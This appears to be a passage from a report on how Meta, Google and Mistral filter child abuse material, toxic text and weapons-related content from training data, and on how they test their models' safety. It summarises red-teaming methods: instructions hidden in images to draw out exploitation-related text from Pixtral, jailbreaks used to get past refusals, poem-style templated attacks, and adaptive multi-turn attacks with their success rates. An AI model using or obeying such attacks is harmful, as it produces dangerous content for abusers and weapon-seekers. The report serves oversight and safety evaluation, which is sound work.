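| Mistral's answer to Portnoff and Simpson | Training data in general | Not stated | Yes, for nudity in images | Not stated |

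Google reported the instances it found to NCMEC. The number was probably small. An NCMEC official told Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made only "a handful of reports" about training data in 2025. Amazon made hundreds of thousands. Meta said it searches its training data but would not say whether it had found anything.

Amazon used hash matching with a deliberately loose threshold, and told Bloomberg that this produced a high percentage of false positives. Its count therefore doesn't show that its data was thousands of times worse. Small counts can also include false positives. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), a paper on an open image dataset, reports 92 PhotoDNA matches. The researchers removed all 92 but thought most were probably false alarms, because a second detection system from Google had not flagged the images. A company that publishes its number of matches therefore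 also needs to publish its threshold and how many matches a person confirmed.

### The Pixtral test

A month after the period covered by Thorn's report, the security company Enkrypt AI published a test of two Mistral models, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, which accept images and text and answer in text. In *Read the latest press release on the multimodal AI red teaming* (2025), the company reported that both models were 60 times more prone to produce text related to child sexual exploitation than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

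In this kind of test, called red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Enkrypt used 500 specially designed prompts, according to Davies's Euronews article *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. Enkrypt attributed the harmful answers to instructions hidden in image files, which a filter that reads only the typed prompt would miss. It accessed Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral-12b through Mistral's own.

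Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the results in detail. It also said it was partnering with Thorn on red teaming for CSAM. Thorn told Euronews that the two were in discussions but were not working together on red teaming at the time. In its answers for the annual report, Mistral said it had assessed all newly hosted models for their ability to produce CSEM before making them available, but it did not give the results.

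Enkrypt sells products that protect AI systems against such attacks, so it benefits when a test finds alarming weaknesses. The result may still be right, but the press release gives the ratio without the failure rates behind it, and a few failures can change a ratio like this a lot. If a comparison model failed on one prompt and Pixtral on 60, one more failure by the comparison model would cut the ratio from 60 to 30. The test therefore supports the claim that Pixtral was much easier to misuse, but not the exact ratio.

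The test is very weak evidence about Mistral's training data. A language model can write a grooming message without having been trained on one, because it has learned about children, sex and persuasion from news stories, novels, court reports and advice to parents. Whether it writes the message when asked depends largely on post-training. Anthropic told Thorn that it was still setting up hash matching for its training data in the year to spring 2025, while Mistral reported running its NSFW filter on every dataset. If differences in harmful answers came from the filtering of training data, Claude should not have done much better than Mistral's models. The more likely explanation is that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse more reliably, or had better safeguards around it.

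Refusals also don't show that a model's training data was filtered. A model that refuses every such request may still have learned from plenty of abusive text, and fine-tuning could make that knowledge accessible again.

### Why outsiders can hardly audit a CSAM filter

Measuring a filter's recall requires running it on examples of what it should catch. Researchers can share collections of toxic comments, but assembling a collection of abuse images is a crime, even for research. The shortage of lawful examples also affects detection tools. *mOSCAR* notes that there are no open CSAM detectors and no open data for training them, since people could misuse both. Its developers used a proprietary classifier from Thorn and removed any document with an image that scored above 0.4. They chose this low threshold to miss as little as possible.

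Testing the finished model is also legally risky. Meta told Thorn that US federal law prohibits creating or attempting to create CSAM, even to test a safety system. This mainly restricts tests of models that generate images.

Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published the web addresses of its images. He could send the addresses to PhotoDNA without looking at the images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection could verify the matches. Outsiders can't repeat this method on the training data of Meta, Google and Mistral, which is unpublished. Even where outsiders can use the method, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another open image dataset, cautions that a search without matches rules out only known images.

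If a developer removes abuse images from a public dataset and uploads the cleaned version, anyone with the old copy can compare the two and find the removed images. *Who's in and who's out?* also warns of this. Developers therefore have a good reason not to publish a list of what they removed, and not publishing one shouldn't count against them.

Reports to NCMEC offer some outside evidence, but they are easy to misread. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how Amazon's 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 were mistaken for reports of AI-generated abuse images. NCMEC's form had one checkbox marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-generated images, users' prompts and old images in training data. Amazon later said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. By then, journalists and politicians had been citing the figure for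 about six months.

Thorn wants governments and companies to form partnerships that let outside experts test models lawfully. In December 2025, it announced a safety protocol, written with the UK government's AI Security Institute, that covers both model training and release (Thorn, 2025). Thorn hopes such technical standards will make third-party audits possible. In the meantime, a developer could safely publish the name of its detection tool, the threshold, the number of matches and how many reviewers confirmed. Open-dataset teams with far smaller budgets have already published some of these details.

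## Toxic and otherwise harmful text

No developer argues for keeping child abuse images in training data. Removing hateful and violent text is more contentious, because a model trained without it may be worse at recognising it. Developers usually call such text "toxic" or "unsafe". "Toxic" mostly means insulting, threatening or hateful. "Unsafe" is vaguer and can also cover extremist propaganda, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for crimes.

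Meta chose not to filter out toxic text for Llama 2, then began removing harmful sites for Llama 3. Google has stated the same aim for its filter in all four generations of Gemma, but has given less and less detail about the method. Mistral has written very little about the subject in its papers.

### Why Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's data

Touvron and colleagues removed some sites full of personal information from Llama 2's datasets but did no further filtering, because they wanted the model to be useful for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. Software that flags abusive posts on a forum, for example, has to deal with coded insults, in which a harmless-looking word or number can be a slur. A model that has often seen the word used as a slur can recognise it, but one trained on carefully cleaned text might not.

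Meta's team also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", in which a filter removes a lot of harmless text by or about a minority group. This can happen because a word such as "gay" appears both in abuse and in ordinary writing about people's lives. By the team's count, about 6.67% of the documents in Llama 2's training data mentioned a term for sexual orientation, and 14.8% of those contained "gay". That is about 1% of all documents, while the team's toxicity classifier flagged only about 0.2%. So if a crude filter removed every document containing "gay", the classifier would not have flagged at least about four in five of them. Meta did not propose such a filter, and a good classifier would make this mistake much less often, but it could still remove some harmless text.

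Touvron and colleagues' last argument was that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to learn to behave safely during post-training. This is plausible, since it is easier to teach a model to avoid something it can already recognise. They cited earlier research but gave no figures of their own alongside the claim.

Meta accepted that this made the pretrained model riskier, and warned developers to deploy Llama 2 only after significant safety tuning. But it released the pretrained model as well as the tuned chat version, so anyone could deploy the pretrained model without that tuning.

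### How Meta measured toxicity

Meta measured how much toxic text it was keeping. Touvron and colleagues analyzed the English text in a random 10% sample of the corpus. They used HateBERT, a language model built to detect abusive language, after fine-tuning it on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about different social groups. The classifier scored each line between 0 and 1, and each document's score was the average of its lines. About 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher.

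The flagged documents would account for about 4 billion of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, or 0.2%, if they were of average length and about as common in the rest of the corpus.

The averaging also hides isolated toxic lines. If a 20-line page has 19 harmless lines that score 0.02 each and one vicious slur that scores 0.98, its average is 0.068, far below the threshold of 0.5. Ten of the 20 lines would have to be such slurs for the page to reach the threshold. The 0.2% therefore covers mainly documents that are toxic throughout and leaves out most pages with only a few hateful comments.

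Some of the flagged documents were probably harmless. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, about half of the 0.2% of documents it flagged would be mistakes. Touvron and colleagues don't give an error rate with the figure. The classifier scored documents for hate and abuse, so a guide to poisoning someone that contained no abusive language would probably have scored close to zero.

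Despite these problems, the disclosure is unusually good. Meta names the classifier, the sample size and the threshold, so readers can interpret the number. Touvron and colleagues also state that they "chose not to scrub toxic data from pretraining", although *Dolma* lists toxicity as "not explicitly discussed" for Llama 2 and infers that Meta "appears" not to have filtered for it.

They also tested whether the pretrained models produced toxic text when given prompts from ToxiGen. The table gives the percentage of outputs classed as toxic.

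| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model | Range across sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 23.00% | 21.77% | 21.77–23.08% |
| Llama 2 | 21.25% | 24.60% | 21.19–26.10% |
| MPT | 22.32% | 22.61% | 22.32–22.61% |
| Falcon | 14.53% | 23.44% | 14.53–23.44% |

Llama 2 did no better than the other models, and Touvron and colleagues speculated that the lack of aggressive filtering might be the reason. The scores are weak evidence for this, because something other than filtering clearly has a large effect on them. The small Falcon model produced much less toxic text than the large one, although the two presumably learned from similar data, and Llama 2's scores neither rise nor fall steadily with size.

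### The case for filtering

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) makes nearly the opposite argument. For an open-source release, it favors making the chatbot itself less likely to write something offensive over adding a safety layer, a second model that checks what the chatbot writes. A safety layer works badly in such a release because it needs more computation and makes the system harder to share, and because users can simply remove it.

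The same paper argues that developers should filter the pretraining dataset, not only the fine-tuning data, because a model that has learned offensive language in pretraining can still produce it after fine-tuning. This is a serious objection to Meta's approach for Llama 2, which relied on later safety tuning that users can undo.

It also describes a filter that removes everything a person wrote if their posts trigger the classifier more than a set number of times. This can catch coded insults that the classifier would miss, but it also removes the person's harmless posts. The method needs data that records who wrote each text, which most web pages lack. Social media posts do record this, so Meta could apply the method to the Facebook and Instagram posts in Llama 4's training data.

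The *InternLM2 Technical Report* disagrees with Meta about usefulness, too. It says that training on toxic and pornographic text can make a model perform worse and more likely to produce unsafe content. After applying their lists of blocked domains and words, InternLM2's developers ran two classifiers over the remaining text, one for pornography and one for toxicity. They and Meta could both be right, because a model learns little about chemistry or grammar from abusive comment threads, which are mostly bad writing, but it does learn what abuse looks like.

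The survey *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) calls rigorous filtering "a double-edged sword". It cites research from 2023 in which biased pretraining data made a model better at understanding and detecting bias. A developer could filter the main model's data and train a separate detector on labelled examples, much as Meta's team did with HateBERT, but the main model might still be worse at related tasks, such as explaining to a teacher why a slogan on a pupil's bag is racist.

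Meta had a reasonable case for keeping at least some hate speech in its training data, since a model needs to have been trained on a slur to recognise it. The case for keeping dangerous instructions is much weaker, because a model can recognise a request for a bomb recipe without having been trained on the recipe.

### Llama 3 and Meta's unnamed safety standards

Meta changed its approach within a year. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes filters designed to remove data from websites likely to contain "unsafe content", and from domains "ranked as harmful according to a variety of Meta safety standards". In its account of the data, Meta doesn't explain the change or say whether it still agrees with the arguments it gave for its approach to Llama 2.

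Filtering by site avoids part of the problem that worried Meta in 2023. Removing a neo-Nazi forum eliminates a concentrated source of hate speech, but the training data still contains slurs from novels, court reports, history books and ordinary comment threads. The model probably learns enough from these to recognise most abuse. The risk of demographic erasure depends on how Meta ranked the domains. If the ranking relied heavily on offensive words, a support forum where gay teenagers repeat the insults they have heard at school could be ranked as harmful.

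"Ranked" suggests that Meta scored each domain and removed those beyond some cut-off, but Meta doesn't say what produced the scores, where the cut-off was or how many domains it removed. It also doesn't name the standards. Some of Meta's safety standards are public, such as the Community Standards for Facebook and Instagram, which cover hateful conduct, violence and fraud, among other things. But those are rules for users' posts, and "a variety of" standards could include internal ones. Readers therefore can't tell whether Meta would treat a site as harmful if it promoted anorexia, sold fake passports or published false cancer cures.

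The filter may also have been narrower in other languages. For multilingual text, which made up 8% of the final training mix, Meta again mentions websites likely to contain unsafe content, but not the ranking of harmful domains. Alternatively, Meta may only have described the filter less fully.

Meta's quality filters probably removed some toxic text in addition to what its safety filters removed. Meta experimented with a fast classifier trained to recognize text that Wikipedia would cite. It also wrote a description of good-quality documents, used Llama 2's chat model to judge which web pages met it, and trained a smaller classifier on those judgments. Both classifiers would presumably give a page of racist abuse a low score.

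Meta could have shown the combined effect by running HateBERT on the new data and comparing the result with the 0.2% it reported in 2023 for toxic text kept in Llama 2's data. Its 2024 description of the Llama 3 training data includes no such figure.

For Llama 4, Meta reduced the explanation to one line in its April 2025 announcement, where it wrote that it used data filtering and other data mitigations to make the models safer during pretraining. The line doesn't name any harms, standards or methods, so readers can't tell whether the filter was stricter than Llama 3's, the same or much weaker.

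### "Unwanted or unsafe utterances" in Gemma 1 to 4

Google wrote in the Gemma 1 report that it filtered the pretraining data "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances", a phrase that has appeared in every main Gemma report since. Utterances are what the model produces, so the phrase describes the behaviour Google hopes to prevent rather than the documents it removes. "Unwanted" is also broad enough to cover racist abuse, swearing in a homework helper and advertisements in the middle of an answer.

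Google has given less detail about its filtering method over time. For Gemma 1, it said it used hand-written rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content". This phrase describes the documents removed, but doesn't distinguish harmful ones from those that are just poorly written. *Gemma 2* refers back to the same techniques without naming them.

Google made its strongest claim in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, which says the team did "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data to make both the pretrained and the fine-tuned models less likely to produce harmful content. Including the pretrained models is important because they have had no safety tuning and anyone can download them. But "considerable" could mean that Google removed a lot of text, used a lot of computation or spent a lot of time on the filter.

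The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes its pretraining filters in a single sentence, which gives three aims: keeping test questions out of the training data, reducing unwanted or unsafe utterances, and reducing recitation. The phrase "considerable safety filtering" no longer appears, and a later section refers instead to "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny". This change in wording doesn't mean that Google weakened the filter. The team says it pretrained Gemma 4 similarly to Gemma 3, and the whole account of the training data is short. Some Gemma 4 models also learned from audio, but the report doesn't explain how the team looked for unsafe content in recordings.

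Google DeepMind also reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. The tested models had already been post-trained, so the results can't show whether a better pretraining filter contributed.

### Why an output policy is not a filtering rule

In the Gemma 2 model card, Google (2024) adds that it filtered the data for quality and safety "in line with our policies", but doesn't list those policies there. Elsewhere in the card, Google says that people tested the model's answers against safety policies covering topics such as child sexual abuse and exploitation, harassment, violence and gore, and hate speech. The filtering probably followed the same policies.

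The later reports give fuller lists. For Gemma 3, the policies cover child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech and harassment, sexually explicit content, and dangerous content such as the promotion of self-harm. They also cover revealing personal information that could lead to harm, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The Gemma 4 list leaves out the last two. In both reports, Google presents the policies as a way to stop its models from *generating* harmful content.

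A policy of this kind covers what a model should not write, so it doesn't settle which documents Google should remove from the training data. For example, a museum's web page might reproduce an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explain how the Nazis used it. Under the policy on hate speech, Gemma should not write a leaflet like that for a user. Google could still keep the page because it is good history, remove it because the leaflet is hateful, or cut the leaflet and keep the explanation. All three choices are "in line with" the policy but would produce different training data.

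The policy on medical advice is even harder to turn into a filter. If it were applied to documents, it might remove most medical books from before 1900, as well as any article that debunks a false cancer cure, because the article has to describe the cure. Google presumably doesn't filter this way, but then it must have some other rule for documents, which it hasn't published.

A filtering rule would also need to specify how much harmful content a document can contain before it is removed. One hateful sentence is the same violation whether a chatbot writes it in a 300-page book or a two-line post, but few developers would remove an entire book from the training data because of one sentence.

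Post-training is the one stage where an output policy works as a filter, because much of the data consists of example answers written by a model, which the policy covers directly. Google removes examples that contain "unsafe or toxic model outputs", and reports doing so for all four generations of Gemma. This step does not filter the pretraining data.

### Mistral 7B's optional safeguards

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's design and test scores but not its pretraining data, so it contains no statement about filtering. Its section on guardrails leaves them to whoever deploys the model.

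One of them is a system prompt, a short instruction that the deployer places before each conversation. Here the instruction is to help "with care, respect, and truth" and to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With this prompt, the model declined to answer all 175 unsafe questions in the team's test. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell slightly, from 6.84 to 6.58. The safeguard is easy to add and effective for an honest company's customer service bot, but a malicious user who runs the model themselves can leave it out.

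The team also showed that the tuned version of Mistral 7B could moderate content by sorting prompts and answers into acceptable and harmful ones. The harmful categories included terrorism, child abuse, fraud, hate, bullying and self-harm. The team reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6%, but counted acceptable prompts as positives, so the recall is the share of acceptable prompts that the model labelled acceptable, not the share of harmful prompts that it caught.

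The test set was balanced, so suppose it had 1,000 acceptable prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. The moderator would let through 956 of the acceptable prompts and wrongly block the other 44. A precision of 99.4% means that about 6 harmful prompts would also get through. In the terms used earlier for filters, the moderator had a recall of about 99.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

This result is very good and fits Meta's argument that a model which has read harmful text can recognise it, but it doesn't show that Mistral left such text in its training data. The model could have learned what fraud and bullying are from news reports, and Jiang and colleagues had also fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets.

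*Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025), an outside study of models that write replies to hate speech, describes a later version of Mistral 7B as having no moderation guardrails, so that it "should have little to no refusals". This is useful for such research because a model that refuses to discuss a hateful post can't write a reply to it.

### Mistral's later papers

The introduction to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes the pretraining data of Mixtral 8x7B only as multilingual. *Magistral* (2025) is about reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model improves by trial and error, so one would not necessarily expect it to describe a pretraining filter. It does describe an experiment in which Mistral fine-tuned its Medium 3 model on about 1.3 million answers from public datasets, written by the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. As with Muse Glimmer, a filter on the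 new model's own training text would not cover the data used to train the other model.

The same problem arises within Mistral's own family of models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the company made three small models from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters. Mistral first pruned this model, cutting out the less important parts of the network until 14 billion parameters remained. It then trained the pruned model on more text to imitate the predictions of Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral repeated the process to get models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

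The small models therefore began with part of what Mistral Small 3.1 had learned. In its training recipe, *Ministral 3* doesn't explain how Mistral filtered that model's training data.

The filters described in the recipe are meant to improve the model's reasoning, not to remove harmful content. Mistral removed worked examples of reasoning that were badly formatted, repetitive or switched language at the wrong moment. It also removed problems in mathematics, code and visual reasoning that were invalid, incomplete, or much too easy or hard. Harmful text without these faults would pass the filters.

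Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), which announced Mistral Large 3 and the Ministral models, doesn't mention filtering or safeguards either. It refers customers to an "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation. A launch announcement is mainly advertising, so little follows from the omission.

Mistral doesn't mention filtering in these documents, but it told Thorn in 2025 that it blocked some domains and ran classifiers over its data. It has since made a statement about illegal content in its summary under EU law. These disclosures don't establish whether Mistral removes legal hate speech, or whether it already had these filters when it trained Mistral 7B.

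### The wording compared

The table covers filters for toxic or generally harmful text in pretraining data. "Not stated" refers only to the documents discussed above.

| Developer | Model | Wording | Stated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | "No additional filtering" | None; Meta measured toxicity but did not remove toxic text |
| Meta | Llama 3 | Removes sites likely to contain "unsafe content" and domains "ranked as harmful" | Filters on websites and domains; basis of the ranking not stated |
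| Meta | Llama 4 | Data filtering alongside other data mitigations | Not stated |
| Google | Gemma 1 | Reduces "unwanted or unsafe utterances" | Hand-written rules and classifiers |
| Google | Gemma 2 | Same aim; model card adds "in line with our policies" | Same techniques as Gemma 1 |
| Google | Gemma 3 | Same aim; "considerable safety filtering" | Not stated |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Same aim; "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny" | Not stated |
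| Mistral | Mistral 7B | No statement | Not stated; optional system prompt and moderation for deployers |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 | No statement about harmful text in the training recipe | Not stated; filters for the quality of post-training examples |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | No statement in the launch announcement | Not stated |

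## Weapons-related material

Pretraining filtering has its best experimental support for text that could help someone build a weapon, mainly because of O'Brien and colleagues' work on biology. Yet the filtering statements in Meta's Llama 3 paper, Google's Gemma reports and Mistral's answers to Thorn do not name chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) material among the content removed from pretraining data. Neither does Meta's list of training safeguards for Muse Glimmer.

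Some of the developers' wording is broad enough to cover weapons-related material. Google's "unsafe utterances" could include instructions for making nerve gas. Meta's "harmful" domains and Mistral's blocklist of sites with illegal or "problematic" content could both include a forum about poisons. Meta also writes on its transparency page that its data processing may include "privacy and safety safeguards". But a filter for harmful sites would probably leave in much of the text that worries biosecurity experts, such as virology papers in respectable journals. A general promise to remove harmful content is therefore weak evidence that a developer removed weapons-related knowledge.

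Meta has published a lot about chemical and biological weapons, but almost all of it concerns its models' knowledge and whether they refuse to answer, rather than what Meta removed from their training data.

### Testing, refusing and removing

Suppose someone asks a model why a virus keeps dying in the laboratory. A test of hazardous knowledge checks whether the model can work out the answer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline the question. A pretraining filter removes the papers and manuals the model would have learned the answer from.

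Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers a model that was closed at the time, uses the Virology Capabilities Test to measure both knowledge and refusals. The test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems in virus experiments. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, well above the virology experts Meta used as a baseline. SecureBio had marked 63 of the test's 101 text-only questions as ones a model should refuse. When Meta removed the answer options and put the questions to its Meta AI product, the product refused 86.7% of the marked ones. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 41.6% on the knowledge test and refused none of the marked questions.

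Neither knowledge-test scores nor refusal rates show whether the developer removed virology papers from the training data. A model can do badly on a knowledge test because it is small, and refusals mostly reflect post-training. In addition, the refusal rate is for Meta AI, which has protections around the model that are not included with the downloadable weights.

### "Filtering the data the model learns from"

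In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), posted the day it launched Muse Spark in April, Meta came close to claiming that it filters weapons-related material from training data. It wrote that it builds in protections at every stage, "from filtering the data the model learns from" to safety training and guardrails in the product.

The post discusses chemical and biological threats, violence, child safety and criminal wrongdoing, but it doesn't tie its remark about filtering to any of them. The remark would be true even if Meta had removed only child abuse images. It also doesn't specify pretraining data, so it could refer to the example answers a model learns from in post-training.

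Meta's safety report, dated 28 April, describes several chemical and biological safeguards: refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), measures to deter persistent malicious users, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. It does not describe removing text from the pretraining data. However, Meta says it is withholding the full list of safeguards because disclosing it would weaken them.

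This is a good reason to keep the details of monitoring secret, because a user who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it, but a weaker reason to conceal a pretraining filter. Disclosing that Meta had removed certain virology papers would not restore the knowledge to the model, although it would give someone with the weights a hint about what to train it on.

Meta may also have left out any mention of a pretraining filter because of how it rates risk. It rates a model before and after adding safeguards, and the first rating is of an "unmitigated" model that has already been pretrained. Any pretraining filter would already have affected that rating, so Meta might not count it among the safeguards that lowered the risk afterwards. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that Meta had no such filter. If it did have one, the filter wasn't enough to keep the unmitigated model out of the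 "high risk" category.

### Why Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk"

Meta defines its risk levels in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it revised in April 2026. A model is "high risk" if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of several threat scenarios. In one, small groups with low or moderate skills succeed at complex chemical or biological work. In another, a well-funded group of experts scales up production of a high-impact agent.

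The revision made it easier for a model to be rated high risk, but weakened the consequences. Under the first version, from February 2025, a model had to "uniquely enable" a scenario to get that rating, and Meta was not to release it. Meta can now deploy a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

Meta's framework doesn't yet set thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons, so its ratings cover only chemical and biological weapons. Meta argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials rather than expert knowledge.

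Much of the evidence for Muse Spark's rating came from 44 tasks that Meta developed with the company Faculty. They represent bottlenecks that would stop or slow an attacker, such as purifying a chemical agent or keeping a plot secret. Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without most of the safety training and used a jailbreak to overcome its remaining refusals. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least 50% of the points on average, and "likely enabling" at 70%.

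| Tasks on which the model was at least "possibly enabling" | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

These are the figures in Meta's charts. Its text gives 53% for Muse Spark on the biological tasks, which doesn't match 8 of 16.

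The totals are 30 of 44 for Muse Spark and 29 for the open-weight model. Meta doesn't name that model but describes it as near the best of the open-weight models. If the tests are sound, anyone could already download a model about as useful to an attacker as Muse Spark would be without its safeguards.

The scores are fairly rough. Meta used the same open-weight model to mark all the answers, including that model's own. Experts listed "critical failures" for each task, but Meta left these out of the reported results because the experts disagreed about how to define them. An answer could therefore score well despite a mistake that would ruin the attempt. Meta regards the scores as a lower bound because the models had no web access or other tools.

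Meta concluded that it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a catastrophe, and it reached similar conclusions for two later versions. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the company could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) keeps the high-risk rating for the model without safeguards. Meta again relied on refusals, deterrence and monitoring, and added safeguards for outside developers' access.

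### How refusals lowered the rating

The framework requires Meta to have strong evidence that its safeguards can withstand attacks before it deploys a high-risk model. For chemical and biological risks, the framework lists safety training and systems that block dangerous outputs as safeguards. It doesn't list removing text from the training data, but the list may be incomplete because the framework introduces it with "may include".

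Meta's example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the prompts in BioTIER, a biosecurity test, and at least 40% under typical jailbreak attacks. Muse Spark scored well above both thresholds. Meta reports that Meta AI refused 98.0% of BioTIER's harmful prompts, and between 92.6% and 99.2% under five kinds of attack.

Those attacks used fixed templates, such as rewriting the request as a poem. A determined attacker would change approach after each refusal. Meta also tested attackers that adapted over several turns, though on harmful requests in general and not specifically on weapons. They succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta reports much better resistance for version 1.1.

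This approach is reasonable for a closed model, because Meta can monitor people who make repeated attempts and fix a jailbreak once someone finds it. Meta also writes in the framework that giving trusted researchers access to its models' chemical and biological abilities with fewer safeguards could have many benefits. If filtering had kept a model from learning the relevant material, Meta couldn't provide those abilities to a vaccine laboratory by turning off refusals. Meta does not present this as an argument against pretraining filtering, but it is a real drawback for a company that wants to offer such access.

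### Muse Glimmer's safeguards

Muse Glimmer, the small open-weight model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, has none of this protection once downloaded. On the model's Hugging Face page, Meta lists three "train-time mitigations". The first is fine-tuning on selected examples of safe behaviour. The second is reinforcement learning that penalises policy violations and rewards helpful answers to legitimate requests. The third is training on artificial examples about handling private information, so that, for example, an AI agent booking a dentist's appointment doesn't pass on the user's salary.

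All three teach the model how to behave, and none removes source text. A heading such as "train-time mitigations" is an obvious place to mention a CBRN filter, so the omission there is more informative than the omission from a launch announcement, though it doesn't prove that Meta had no filter. The card also describes the training data as "curated and enriched" by Meta's staff and outside vendors, which could mean that they removed hazardous documents but could equally mean that they chose well-written ones.

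Meta rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower", based partly on the tests in the table below. The Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 and Kimi K3 figures are from the Muse Glimmer card, and the Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark figures are from the Muse Spark report. Small differences between figures from the two documents may reflect how Meta ran the tests.

| Test, % correct | Llama 4 Maverick | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
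|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.2 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens | 44.9 | 52.3 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Virology | 26.1 | 37.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 64.7 | 80.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Meta says that Muse Glimmer is roughly level with other models of its size and below larger open-weight models on every test. It concludes that the release is unlikely to enable new threats, because someone planning an attack can already download better models.

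This is a sensible way to estimate what one more release adds, but it doesn't show that the available models are safe. Kimi K3 scored higher than Muse Spark on two of these four tests, and Meta had rated Muse Spark high risk without its safeguards. If every developer compares its new model with the most capable one already released, each release can look harmless while the overall danger grows. Muse Glimmer is also designed to run offline on a single consumer computer, which makes it more convenient than a much larger model for someone who wants to avoid attention.

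Meta also ran Muse Glimmer through its tests of attackers' bottlenecks and again rated the risk as moderate or lower. The card doesn't include scores for these tests, so readers can't compare the result with Muse Spark's 30 of 44.

### The release of Muse Spark's weights

Meta's safety argument for Muse Spark relied on refusals and monitoring on its own servers. Meta can't monitor downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open, the open-weight version from October 2026, so the lack of a stated filter for CBRN material in the training data matters more for that version.

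Meta gave two safety reasons for the release: the extra safety post-training, and that the model had met the release thresholds in a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta's PyTorch team wrote in a post that the extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

According to the same post, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3. A base model usually comes directly from pretraining, so Meta probably did not pretrain a separate version on more strictly filtered text for the open release. It may have filtered the data for both models.

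Meta's April safety report doesn't establish whether the open release was safe, because it left out malicious fine-tuning. Meta had assumed that users would not have the weights. This was reasonable for a chatbot, but anyone can fine-tune Muse Spark Open, and the PyTorch team provides tools for it.

In its April framework, Meta commits to considering attackers who continue training an openly released model. It also commits to training the model further in the relevant subject itself, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. This is a much better test for open weights than counting refusals, and the one on which a good pretraining filter should make a difference. In its October announcement, Meta doesn't give a result from such a test or a chemical and biological rating for the model before safeguards. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full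 evaluation report.

### Tests of Llama, Gemma and Mistral's models

For Llama 3, Meta ran an uplift study in which teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant improvement from using the model.

An uplift study assesses the risk more directly than a multiple-choice test because it measures how much a model helps people beyond what a search engine provides. But its result depends on the model's abilities at the time and on how well people have learned to use it. Llama 3 might have added little because Meta had removed dangerous text, because the model was not very good at planning, or because the participants could find the same text online. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also has little bearing on newer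 models, as the higher scores of Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark suggest.

Google tested Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 for CBRN knowledge. It used its own multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a separate set on chemical hazards. The tests therefore included radiological and nuclear knowledge, which Meta's framework leaves for later. Google concluded that both generations had low CBRN knowledge, but it did not publish the scores or explain what it would count as high.

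A successful CBRN filter should leave a model with little CBRN knowledge, but one would also expect fairly small models to do poorly on hard questions. Google described "considerable safety filtering" for Gemma 3 but didn't connect it with the CBRN result. To show that the filter was responsible, Google would have to train a similar model on unfiltered data and compare the two, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

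Meta's tests suggest that Gemma 4 has a fair amount of knowledge about practical biology. The 31-billion-parameter version scored higher than Muse Glimmer on three of the four tests in the table and higher than Llama 4 Maverick on all four. These results don't contradict Google's findings, which were about earlier models and used different questions, but "low" may no longer apply to Gemma 4.

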